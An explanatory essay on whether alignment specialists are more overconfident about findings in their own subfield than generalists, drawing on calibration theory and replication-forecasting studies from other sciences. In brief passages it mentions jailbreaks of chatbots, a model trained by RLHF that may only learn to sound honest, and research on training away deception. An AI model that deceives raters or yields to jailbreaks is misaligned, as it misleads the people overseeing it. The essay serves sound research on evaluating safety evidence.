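# Do Specialists Overrate Alignment Findings in Their Own Subfield More Than Generalists Do?

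## What the question means and how it could be tested

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and to check whether they do. It has several subfields, each with its own methods, and outsiders often lack the time to read a subfield's papers in detail. So when a developer, funder or regulator wants to know whether a safety method works, the obvious person to ask is a researcher who works on it. That researcher probably knows the method's weak points better than anyone, but has also put years into it and may believe its results more than the evidence warrants. It is an open question whether specialists in interpretability, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or adversarial robustness are more overconfident about findings in their own subfield than outside researchers and forecasters are.

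Funders already use this kind of judgement. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 experts to rate 105 areas of AI safety and security research for importance and tractability, and encouraged them to rate only areas in which they had expertise. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, forecasting new capabilities as models grow, and all three gave it a perfect score. Because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether experts favoured their own areas. They hoped that asking everyone about their own areas would spread any bias evenly. An even bias would leave the ranking intact but still inflate the scores. That matters because 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area as both important and tractable, and *Expert Survey* presents this to funders as a strong signal.

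Decisions to release a model may also come to depend on such judgements. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists structured expert judgement among the kinds of argument that go into one. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) took a seven-component fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse and calculated that 95% confidence in the overall claim required 99.3% confidence in each component. If the components are independent and all of them must hold, the overall confidence is 0.993 to the seventh power, or about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each component, it drops to about 70%. So a specialist who says 99.3% for each component when 95% would be right is off by about four points on each and about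 25 on the whole. Barrett and colleagues want outside challengers whose job is to find flaws, since developers have blind spots about their own systems.

### The three subfields

Interpretability is the study of how a trained model's internal workings produce its behaviour. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, its activations, and passes them through many layers. Researchers look for structure in these numbers. A typical claim is that one direction among them, a "steering vector", corresponds to a trait such as honesty, so that adding the vector makes the model more honest and measuring how strongly it is present shows when the model is being dishonest. The claim could hold for the prompts the researchers used to find the vector but not for others.

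RLHF trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and the first model gets a reward for answers that the second scores highly. A typical claim is that this training makes a model refuse dangerous requests and that the refusals last. The claim that they last is easier to get wrong. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 open models from thirteen families, reports that post-training and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) may systematically degrade safety behaviour.

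Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail, and also the name of the subfield that studies this. For a chatbot, the best-known attack is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it should refuse. A typical claim is that a new defence stops such attacks. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of request. It also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. This evidence supports the claim that safeguards are making attacks harder, but not the stronger claim that they stop attacks.

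### How a finding can fail

A finding holds up if it survives repetition, other models or data, stronger baselines and stronger tests. A reversal is a published finding that later turns out to be false, much weaker or much narrower than originally claimed. Reversals can happen in several quite different ways.

The simplest failure is that the result does not repeat. In machine learning this can happen even when the model and the test are nominally the same. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, ran one small open model through three widely used evaluation packages with the same nominal settings and found that tests of the same name were not equivalent across packages. Estimates can also be unstable in interpretability, where researchers search for "circuits", the parts of a network that carry out a given task. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that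 a single unstable estimate of a circuit can lead to unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

Other findings replicate on the original model but do not carry over to other models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) examines which parts of a claim about one model's internal mechanism should generalise. Its experiments gave some encouraging results: training runs from different random starting points developed in strikingly similar ways, and developmental milestones correlated highly across models. A result can also fail to carry over to new data on the same model. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) concludes that steering vectors may work for monitoring a trait in data close to the setting they came from, but will be unreliable on data from other settings.

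A finding can also be real even if the method it supports fails to beat a baseline, the simple method that any new one ought to outperform. *AXBENCH* (2025) is a benchmark that compares interpretability methods for detecting and steering concepts with plain prompting and finetuning. If asking a model to be honest works as well as adding the honesty vector, the vector may still be of scientific interest, but the claim that it is a useful means of control has failed. Steering may also change a model's behaviour for reasons unconnected with the vector's label, and *SteerCheck* (2026) examines what controls a researcher needs before attributing the change to the labelled concept.

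Other findings fail under a stronger test. A defence may stop every attack tried in the original paper but fail against an attacker who has studied it. A model may behave well in single exchanges but badly over a long conversation. This kind of failure matters most for safety claims, because they are usually claims that something bad will not happen, and such claims easily pass a weak test.

A single claim can face several of these tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten known alignment failures, such as deception. The AI company Anthropic, which published the work on its research blog, reports that the best method against deception outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers. It also worked in an audit over several turns of conversation and on a model 4.5 times larger, according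 to Anthropic. The study did not test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Someone asked "will this hold up?" could reasonably give a much lower probability for further training than for the larger model.

That ambiguity can look like overconfidence. A specialist who says 90%, meaning that the result will repeat, may not disagree with an outsider who says 50%, meaning that it will still be true of next year's models. Evidence from the social sciences shows how much the answer can depend on the check. SCORE, a large research programme on the credibility of social and behavioural science, tested a subset of 3,900 published claims in several ways. According to the summary in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026), most claims could be reproduced from the original data and code, only about a third held up when independent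 analysts reanalysed them, and half of the well-powered replications again found a statistically significant effect, typically a much smaller one. Someone who gave every claim a 50% chance would have been roughly right about replication but too optimistic about reanalysis.

*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a founding document for a team that set out to replicate AI safety papers, argues that influential papers are rarely plainly wrong, and that most empirical claims are true in some sense but incomplete. If so, a forecasting question that allows only "true" or "false" as answers will miss much of what is wrong with these findings.

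### Specialists, generalists and novices

A specialist is a researcher who publishes on the topic of the finding being judged. The label depends on the finding, so an interpretability researcher is a specialist on steering vectors but a generalist on RLHF. A generalist is a competent judge from outside the topic, either a researcher in another subfield, who knows machine learning, or a practised forecaster, who may know little about it but has long experience of assigning probabilities to events. Superforecasters are generalist forecasters whom tournament organisers have selected for their strong record of accuracy.

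Students and laypeople without research experience in the field count as novices, not generalists. Studies of expertise often compare experts with novices because novices are easy to recruit. Such a study can soundly show that professors outperform students without showing whether they outperform competent colleagues from a neighboring department.

### Overconfidence and accuracy

Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* distinguishes three things psychologists call overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance, wrongly placing oneself above others, and being too precise in one's beliefs. In forecasts about findings, overconfidence means stating probabilities that are too high or ranges that are too narrow. For example, a specialist is overconfident if they give each of a set of findings an 80% chance of holding up and only 60% do, or if they predict that a defence will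 stop between 90% and 95% of attacks and results keep falling outside such ranges.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often findings hold up. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to findings that hold up than to those that fail. The Brier score combines the two by taking the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the finding holds up and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

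A specialist can be more overconfident than a generalist and still be more accurate by the Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome (1 if a finding holds up, 0 if it fails). Lower scores are better. If six of ten findings hold up, a specialist might give 95% to each of those six and 55% to each of the four that fail. The specialist's average forecast is then 79%, well above the 60% that hold up. The squared gap is 0.05² = 0.0025 for each success and 0.55² = 0.3025 for each failure, so the Brier score is 0.12. A generalist who gives every finding 60% is perfectly calibrated, but the squared gap is 0.16 for each success and 0.36 for each failure, so the Brier score is 0.24, about twice the specialist's.

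Splitting the score into parts shows how this can be. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, review a standard formula: the Brier score equals uncertainty plus miscalibration minus discrimination. Uncertainty belongs to the set of findings, not to the judge. It is the score of someone who always states the true overall rate, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. (Merkle and Hartman add up the squared gaps for both outcomes, "holds up" and "fails", so their figures run from 0 to 2 and are twice the ones here.)

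| | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the six that hold up | 95% | 60% |
| Forecast for the four that fail | 55% | 60% |
| Average forecast | 79% | 60% |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Miscalibration | 0.12 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Any comparison of specialists and generalists therefore has to report calibration and discrimination separately. They also matter to different people. A funder who wants to pick the best six of the ten findings can rely on the specialist's forecasts, which rank them perfectly. Someone who needs a probability to use in a safety case calculation would be misled by the specialist's 55% for findings that all fail. Poor calibration is also easier to correct than poor discrimination. A reader who knew this specialist's habits could treat 95% as "yes" and 55% as "no" and get every finding right, but no adjustment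 can produce a ranking from ten identical forecasts.

The Brier score has another problem in small samples. If every finding in a set fails, discrimination can't be measured, and the most pessimistic judge gets the best score whether or not that pessimism is based on any knowledge.

### The ideal test

A direct test would start with a sample of published findings from all three subfields. A written rule for each finding would define what counts as holding up, including on which models, against which baseline and under which attack. Specialists, researchers from other subfields and experienced forecasters would each estimate the probability that each finding holds up. Then a team with no stake in the results would run the replications.

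The forecasts have to be made before data collection. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* argues that such forecasts give a fixed benchmark for whether a result is surprising, and afterwards it is too easy to remember having had doubts.

Every specialist would also have to judge findings outside their subfield, because some people are optimistic about all findings. For example, interpretability researchers might give interpretability findings an average 80% chance of holding up when 60% do, and RLHF findings 75% when 70% do. They would be overrating interpretability findings by 20 points and RLHF findings by 5, so about 15 points of the error would be specific to their own subfield. RLHF researchers would then need to show the reverse pattern, overrating RLHF findings more than interpretability findings. If they also overrated interpretability findings by 20 points,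 the likelier explanation would be that interpretability papers mislead readers in general.

The choice of findings can bias the test. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* includes, among its criteria for choosing papers, whether a paper seems unlikely to replicate. That is sensible for a team with a small budget, but a sample of shaky papers would make forecasters look overconfident if they had the average paper in mind. Choosing which findings to replicate at random avoids this, and it lets forecasters judge more findings than the team can afford to replicate. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes an early plan for SCORE that would collect confidence scores for about 3,000 publications and run about 100 direct replications and 150 replications on other data.

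Alignment research has few outcomes to score forecasts against. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten papers on RLHF, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to elicit bad behaviour), interpretability and robustness. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. With only ten papers and one coder, this is a pilot. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs up to 28%, which would still be low.

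Replications can be wrong too. The replication team says in its principles that a replication is "just as dubious as the paper itself", and proposes to consult the original authors when something does not work. AI agents might make replication cheap enough to do at scale, but they are not yet reliable judges. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), an agent named Faraday replicated claims from some papers but failed to replicate results from several others that its developers had good reason to trust.

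No published study appears to have run this test on alignment researchers. The closest is a cancer biology study, *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman, 2017), in which experts forecast replications inside and outside their identified specialty. Some of the remaining evidence concerns other sciences, and some compares experts with generalists on political or technological events instead of research findings. The alignment findings that later failed to hold up have known outcomes, but usually nobody recorded a probability beforehand.

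## Why specialists might trust their own field too much, or too little

Without a direct test, theory can give some idea of what to look for. There are reasonable arguments both that specialists will overrate findings in their own subfield and that they will judge those findings better than anyone else. These arguments lead to different predictions about which specialists will misjudge findings, and which findings they will misjudge.

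### Choosing a field because it looks promising

Specialists might overrate their own field because of how people choose what to work on, even without vanity or self-interest. People tend to work on what they think is promising, and first impressions of a field contain errors. A student who overestimates interpretability is more likely to go into it than one who underestimates it, so the people who enter the field will on average have started with too high an opinion of it. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, argues more generally that someone who picks the action that looks most likely to succeed is more likely to have overestimated its chances than underestimated them. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the same problem for analysts who choose the option with the highest estimated value and are then disappointed by the result.

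A small model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a student is choosing among five fields. Each field's true promise is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The student's estimate of each field's promise has an independent error drawn from the same distribution, and the student joins the field that looks best.

The variances of promise and error add, so the student's impressions have variance 2 and standard deviation √2, or about 1.41. The largest of five independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.163, so the student's impression of the best-looking field averages 1.163 × √2 ≈ 1.64. Promise and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of any impression. The chosen field's true promise therefore averages about 0.82 (1.163 ÷ √2), and the student overestimates it by the same amount on average.

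The student has still chosen well, since an average field scores 0, but thinks the field is twice as good as it is. An outsider who did not choose among these fields may have equally noisy impressions, with errors unrelated to the student's. Such an outsider would rate the student's field 0.82 on average, which is correct. Any one outsider may be badly wrong, but outsiders' errors cancel out, unlike those of the people who joined.

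The size of the bias depends heavily on the error in the estimates. If the standard deviation of the error is 0.5 instead of 1, the average overestimate falls from 0.82 to 0.26, and if it is 2, the overestimate rises to 2.08. The overestimate also grows slowly with the number of fields, reaching 1.09 with ten fields and a standard deviation of 1. Larger real differences between fields reduce the bias, because the field that looks best is then more likely to be the best. In a correction to their original simulation results, Smith and Winkler (2007) still found less disappointment when the true values lay further apart. This suggests that the bias should be strongest in young subfields, where a newcomer has little evidence to use.

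Outsiders are not always as neutral as the one in the model. An RLHF researcher may have considered interpretability and turned it down. Each person's five errors average to zero, so if the error on the chosen field is +0.82, the errors on the other four must average about −0.21. Part of any gap between the two groups' ratings of interpretability would then come from RLHF researchers underrating it. A practised forecaster who never considered joining either subfield avoids this problem. Outsiders may also have read the same enthusiastic papers and posts as the student. If the correlation between their errors and the student's is 0.5, their bias is half the student's, about 0.41.

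A good reply to this argument is that a sensible person would allow for the effect. In the model, half of any impression is error, so the student should halve every impression, which moves it towards the average of 0. The best-looking field then gets the correct estimate, 0.82. Halving doesn't change the order of the fields, so the student still makes the same choice. Smith and Winkler propose a correction of this kind, which *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes as hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Their method in effect uses the whole set of options to work out how much to distrust each estimate.

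The reply works if people know how noisy their impressions are. A student who thinks the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is really 1 will keep 80% of each impression instead of 50%, and will still overestimate the chosen field by about 0.49. *Overconfidence by Bayesian Rational Agents* (Van den Steen, 2010) argues that even rational people tend to overestimate the precision of their final estimates, and that this tends to get worse as they collect more data. Shrinking also fails if people start with different prior beliefs about what will work, as they do in Van den Steen's 2004 argument. Someone who shrinks an impression towards an optimistic prior will still have an optimistic estimate.

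Experience should reduce the bias. If the student later gets four more independent impressions of the field, each as noisy as the first, and averages all five, the expected overestimate drops to about 0.16. But some people who are disappointed by what they see will leave, so people whose later impressions were also too favorable will be overrepresented among those who stay.

The model covers researchers' opinions of a field's promise, which may not extend to individual findings. Someone can think interpretability is the most promising approach to alignment and still doubt a particular steering result. The bias carries over to findings only if researchers rely on their opinion of the field when they judge a paper, which seems likely when the paper leaves many questions open. One way to check is to compare researchers who chose their subfield with those whose supervisor or employer assigned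 them to it. The assigned researchers should show less of this bias.

### Careers and failed replications

Once people join a field, they have reasons to want its results to be true. An interpretability researcher's next grant and their students' job prospects depend partly on whether other people think interpretability works. That might lead researchers to express more confidence than they have, or it might change what they believe. Anonymous forecasts scored for accuracy should remove most of the exaggeration, but they would do much less about sincere optimism.

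Incentives can also make specialists careful. Researchers lose standing with the colleagues who matter most to their careers if they vouch for a result that later proves wrong, and they gain a good paper by refuting a well-known one. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, observe that people in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error seem to know the limits of their competence. So career incentives probably inflate researchers' confidence most in their own papers and the methods those papers rest on, and may well lower their confidence in a rival group's paper in the same subfield.

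Specialists may also explain away failures. Van den Steen's 2004 model predicts, without assuming dishonesty, that people will credit success to their own choice of action and blame failure on outside factors. The same thing can happen with replications. Suppose a specialist gives a finding a 90% chance of being true and an outsider gives it 50%. They agree that a replication will fail 30% of the time if the finding is true, because of bugs or badly chosen settings, and 90% of the time if it is false. If the replication fails, then by Bayes' rule the specialist should now give the finding a 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.09) = 75% chance of being true, and the outsider should give it 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.45) = 25%.

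The specialist concludes that the replicators probably made a mistake, and the outsider concludes that the finding is probably false. Both have updated correctly. A second independent failure would lower the specialist's confidence in the finding to 50% and the outsider's to 10%, so enough replications would correct a specialist who started out too confident. Judging from Navaie's pilot, however, alignment research has few replications.

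Specialists who blame a failed replication on how it was run are sometimes right, since someone who has used the method many times may recognise a bad learning rate at once. Outsiders can find it hard to tell a good diagnosis from an excuse. The diagnosis is more credible if the specialist named the condition that matters before the replication failed.

### What specialists know and outsiders don't

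Specialists also know things that never get into papers. Suppose a group tries a steering method on ten models, gets it to work on three, and writes a paper about only those three. An outsider reads about three successes in three attempts, while a specialist who talks to the group at a conference also hears about the seven failures. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success on the next model by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The outsider gets 4/5, or 80%, and the specialist gets 4/12, or 33%.

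In this example the specialist is the sceptic, whereas the usual worry is that specialists trust their field too much. The specialist's knowledge should also help them tell strong findings from weak ones, because it concerns particular papers. They might know that one result depends on an odd prompt format and that another beat a baseline nobody had tuned. An outsider who discounts every published finding equally can't pick out the bad ones.

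A paper's authors usually know the most about its failed attempts, but they also have the most to lose if the paper is wrong. Specialists in other groups who have tried to build on the method may be the best judges, because they have seen it fail and have less reason to defend it.

Outsiders mostly see abstracts, talks and publicity, which leave out the awkward details. They can also misjudge a field because they don't know what counts as good evidence in it. In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne used the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts judging questions in another field, where they lack the relevant evidence or skills. A robustness researcher might dismiss an interpretability result because nobody tested it against an adaptive attacker, even though the claim was only about how the model processes ordinary text. Experts are at greater risk of this than laypeople because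 they have real expertise in their own field and are used to being right.

But a ban on trespassing would leave each field to judge its own work. Skills also often transfer between fields: a statistician can spot a sample that is too small in any subject, and any machine learning researcher can ask whether a simpler method would have done as well. The subfields of alignment share models, tools and much of their mathematics, so a researcher who judges another subfield is less far outside their expertise than a physicist who judges medicine. Ballantyne's warning therefore applies most to questions that depend on local knowledge, such as whether an unusual experimental setting matters, and less to questions about sample sizes and baselines. It applies least to base rates, because a forecaster who has counted how many earlier defences survived a year of attacks can give a reasonable first estimate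 for the latest one while understanding very little about it.

### Experiments on expertise and confidence

These are arguments about what could happen, but psychologists have tested one of them in the laboratory, the idea that feeling like an expert raises confidence faster than accuracy. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people how well they knew terms that did not exist. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, 100 participants in one experiment rated their general knowledge of personal finance and their familiarity with 15 financial terms. The researchers had invented three of the terms, including "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit". People who rated their own financial knowledge highly claimed more familiarity with the invented terms, whatever their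 actual knowledge.

The effect was specific to the domain, so people who thought they knew a lot about biology overclaimed in biology. Warning participants that some terms were fictitious did not weaken the link between self-rated knowledge and overclaiming, which counts against the idea that the self-declared experts were showing off. In another experiment, the researchers gave some participants an easy geography quiz, others a hard one and others none. Those who took the easy quiz felt more knowledgeable and were more likely to claim familiarity with places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. Because the researchers assigned the quizzes at random, this is good evidence that feeling knowledgeable causes some of the overclaiming.

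*Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do* (Fradera, 2015) draws the broad conclusion in its title from five studies with 570 participants. The key measure in those studies was how expert people felt, so they are much weaker evidence about real experts. *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024) later looked at actual knowledge, combining 17 studies and also comparing experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology. It found that people who knew more about a topic overclaimed less. The effect was modest, but it was strongest among people who felt like experts, the group most prone to overclaiming. In alignment, someone who has read a dozen interpretability papers and found them easy to follow might therefore be more likely to overclaim than someone who has spent five years writing them.

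*Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Han and Dunning, 2024) tested experts and nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment, and asked how confident they were in each answer. Experts were less overconfident overall because they got more answers right, according to *The Overconfidence Game*, a summary from the study's funder, the John Templeton Foundation. When experts were wrong, they were at least as confident as nonexperts who were wrong. If alignment specialists are similar, their average forecast might look fine, but they would be no less confident than anyone else in the findings that fail, which is where overconfidence does the damage in a safety case.

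*Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports the experiment closest in design to the ideal test. Its participants were 92 students at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) and 43 information technology (IT) professionals. Everyone answered 20 questions about the university and 20 about the IT industry, so each group was expert in one domain and novice in the other, and any general difference between the groups cancelled out. For each question, such as what percentage of the university's students came from San Diego, participants gave a range they were 90% sure contained the answer.

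| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals containing the true value, percentage questions | 44% | 41% |
| Intervals containing the true value, quantity questions | 43% | 36% |
| What another group of students expected, percentage questions | 75% | 48% |

Well-calibrated people would have scored 90%, so both groups were severely overconfident. The small difference on percentage questions was not statistically significant. The difference on quantity questions was significant, but McKenzie and colleagues suspect it arose because the IT quantities were so large, averaging over 27 billion, that students could not make their intervals wide enough.

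On percentage questions, the midpoints of the experts' intervals were closer to the truth, which should have raised their hit rate, but their intervals were also narrower, which lowered it again. An expert who halves both the typical error and the width of the interval is just as overconfident as before, but gives a much more useful estimate. McKenzie and colleagues also asked 136 students to predict the percentage results. The students correctly expected narrower and better-centred intervals from experts, but wrongly expected much better calibration too, and McKenzie and colleagues conclude that people may consult experts for the wrong reason. A funder who asks a specialist how much a defence will reduce successful attacks should probably take the middle of the range seriously but widen the range.

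McKenzie and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed results. Graduate students in finance were more overconfident about stock prices than undergraduates were. Professional auditors did far better, with 98% intervals for account balances that contained the true figure 93% of the time. But those auditors had received detailed training in stating probabilities, so their knowledge of auditing may explain little of that result.

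No one in these experiments had to judge whether a research finding would hold up, and most of the experiments compared experts with novices. The results still give strong reason to doubt that specialist knowledge alone produces good calibration, but much less reason to believe the stronger claim that specialists are worse calibrated than outsiders.

### Feedback in the three subfields

Practice with clear results might produce good calibration. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* reviews evidence that a lot of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence, but notes that people rarely get such feedback in life. Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied the skilled intuitions of people such as firefighters. They expected to disagree, but similarly concluded that intuition is trustworthy under two conditions. The environment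 must contain valid cues, meaning observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and people must have a chance to learn these cues through prolonged practice with feedback "that is both rapid and unequivocal".

Nurses who care for premature babies meet both conditions reasonably well, and some can spot an infection before a blood test detects it. Stock pickers don't meet them, and neither did the political experts in Philip Tetlock's study of long-term forecasts. People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they meet the conditions. Kahneman and Klein point out that confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is, so flimsy, redundant evidence can make people very confident. Ten papers that use the same method on the same small model are very consistent with one another, so they can make a specialist more confident than the evidence justifies.

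Professionals can also be skilled at some of their tasks and not others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. Something similar probably holds within each alignment subfield. An interpretability researcher who has steered a model hundreds of times may be very good at guessing which layer to intervene on, but has had far less practice predicting whether a published result will hold up on next year's models. The researcher can easily bring the confidence earned on the first task to the second.

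Adversarial robustness has the clearest feedback of the three subfields. Someone trying to get a forbidden answer from a chatbot can often tell quickly whether the attack worked. But a failed attack is only weak evidence that the defence is strong, because the attacker may have run out of ideas. Attackers therefore get frequent, hard evidence that defences break, while people who test their own defences can see a long run of failed attacks and mistake it for proof of strength. If this reasoning is right, robustness researchers who mainly build attacks should be well calibrated about new defences, and those who mainly build defences could be badly overconfident about their own.

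RLHF researchers get feedback quickly too, but it can mislead. During training, they can watch the reward score, which predicts how much people will like the model's answers, go up. Soon afterwards, human raters can compare the new model's answers with the old one's. If the claim is that the new model is more honest, a rising score could equally mean that it has become better at sounding honest. Kahneman and Klein use Robin Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments that teach the wrong lesson. The example is an early twentieth-century physician who had intuitions about which patients would develop typhoid and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions came true. RLHF carries a milder version of this risk, because training pushes a model towards whatever raters approve of, which makes their later approval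 weak evidence of anything else. Whether refusals last depends on further training, perhaps by another company, and the original researchers may never hear about it.

Interpretability researchers can add a vector to a model's activations and see within seconds whether the output changes. It is harder to establish whether it changed for the reason they think, because nobody has a known correct account of a large model's inner workings to check against. Researchers can check explanations of small networks they built to work in a known way, but methods that succeed there may not work on large models. Comparing a method with plain prompting, as AXBENCH does, shows clearly whether the method is useful, though the comparison may come long after the original papers. Interpretability specialists should therefore be better at predicting whether an effect will repeat than whether its explanation is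 right.

These are guesses based on how the work is done, and they don't show that outsiders would do better, because where specialists can't learn the cues, outsiders usually can't either. In such settings, a simple statistical rule may be more likely than an outsider to beat a specialist. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, in which mechanical prediction beat professionals' judgement in 63, did about equally well in 65 and did worse in 8. They attribute the advantage largely to consistency, since a rule uses a weak cue the same way every time.

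## Forecasts of replications and experiments in other sciences

Researchers in other sciences have written down probabilities before a replication or an experiment finished and then compared them with the result. This is part of what nobody appears to have done in alignment. Most of these studies mainly tested whether anyone can predict research results at all, and compared specialists with other people only as a side question. The comparison group was sometimes students or laypeople and sometimes researchers from neighbouring topics, who make the better test.

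### Cancer researchers inside and outside their specialty

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat experiments from high-impact papers published between 2010 and 2012. While it was under way, Benjamin and colleagues collected forecasts for its first six replications in mice, most of which carried human tumours. To find specialists, they searched for papers that cited each original study or that PubMed listed as similar to it. They invited the papers' corresponding authors and anyone whose name appeared three times. Only about 6% of the people their emails reached took part, but these 138 were experts who had published about 90 papers each on average.

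Each survey covered three of the six studies. For each study, the experts received the key figure and links to the original paper and the replication plan. They estimated the probability that the replication would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction, and the probability that the effect would be at least as large as the original. Benjamin and colleagues counted a forecast as within an expert's specialty if their search for experts on that study had turned up that person, and as outside it otherwise. The outsiders were therefore other cancer researchers from the same pool, which makes them a much better comparison group than students.

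On average, the experts gave the replications a 75% chance of reaching statistical significance and a 50% chance of matching the original effect size. When Benjamin and colleagues scored the forecasts, five replications had been completed, and all five had failed on both measures. Always answering 50% would have given a Brier score of 0.25, and only 4% of the experts did better than that on significance.

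| Mean Brier score (lower is better) | Significance | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, studies within their specialty | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Experts, studies outside it | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Experts, the three studies that trainees also judged | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Trainees | 0.51 | 0.25 |

The experts were more optimistic about their own specialty, where 63% of their forecasts were at 75% or higher, compared with 51% outside it. The 95% confidence interval for that 12-point gap runs from 2 to 22 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The gap in accuracy is less certain. It was 0.09 for forecasts of significance, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15 that just includes zero, and there was hardly any gap for forecasts of effect size. The abstract's unqualified claim that experts with more topic-specific expertise were less accurate is a bit stronger than these numbers support.

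Benjamin and colleagues suggest that specialists may take an "inside view", concentrating on the details of the experiment in front of them when the failure rate of similar experiments would be a better guide. Experts may also simply be more doubtful about other people's research. The recruitment method is another possible explanation. People often cite a paper because they believe it and have built on it, so a search for citing authors will tend to find researchers who already liked the finding and miss those who tried the method, gave up and never published anything about it.

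Experts with higher h-indices gave lower forecasts and scored better. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) The top two-thirds by h-index still scored worse within their specialty than outside it, but the gap was 0.03, compared with 0.09 for the bottom third. Experts who reported more confidence scored worse.

### Six failures out of six

Every replication failed, so none of these comparisons can distinguish skill from pessimism, as Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge. The experts with high h-indices may have understood the experiments better, or they may just have been more pessimistic about cancer research.

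When every replication fails, the squared gap between forecast and outcome is the square of the forecast. Always forecasting a 78% chance of success would then give a Brier score of 0.61, and always forecasting 72% would give 0.52. By this measure, the experts were only about six percentage points more optimistic within their specialty than outside it. The next table gives the scores for constant forecasts at different success rates.

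| Constant forecast | No replications succeed | 43% succeed | 90% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% (like experts within their specialty) | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 72% (like experts outside it) | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.51 |

If more than 75% of the replications had succeeded, the same forecasts would have made the specialists look like the better judges.

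The middle column is closest to the project's final results. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) found that, of 97 effects that the original papers had reported as positive and that could be tested for significance, 43% were significant again in the same direction. If the mouse studies had succeeded at that rate, forecasts of 78% and 72% would both have been far too high, and the specialists would still have scored worse, but by 0.04 instead of 0.09. This comparison is rough because the project also included experiments on cells, which the experts might have rated differently.

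Forecasters could also have been too sceptical. Before the project began, the drug companies Amgen and Bayer had reported success rates of 11% and 25% in reproducing promising preclinical findings. A forecaster who took the outside view and said 25% every time would have done very well on the first five mouse studies, but slightly worse over the whole project than someone who always said 50%.

The sixth mouse study also failed. Shan, Fung and colleagues (2017), in *Replication Study*, tested a leukaemia drug that had extended median survival from 14 to 21 days in the original experiment. In the replication, which had to use a lower dose, treated mice survived a median of 18.5 days and untreated mice 19. If each of the six studies had an independent 43% chance of success, all six would fail only about 3% of the time (0.57⁶ ≈ 0.034). So the mouse experiments were probably harder to repeat than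 the project's average experiment, and the experts did not anticipate this.

The experts' scores on effect size make their forecasts look better than they were, because the forecasts centred on 50%, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcome. In the full project, only 3 of the 97 effects were as large in the replication as in the original, and the median effect was 85% smaller. By these figures, the experts' average forecast was about 47 percentage points too high on effect size and 32 too high on significance. The estimates that reach high-impact journals are mostly ones that came out high, whereas a forecast of 50% would be sensible if original estimates were as likely to be too low as too high.

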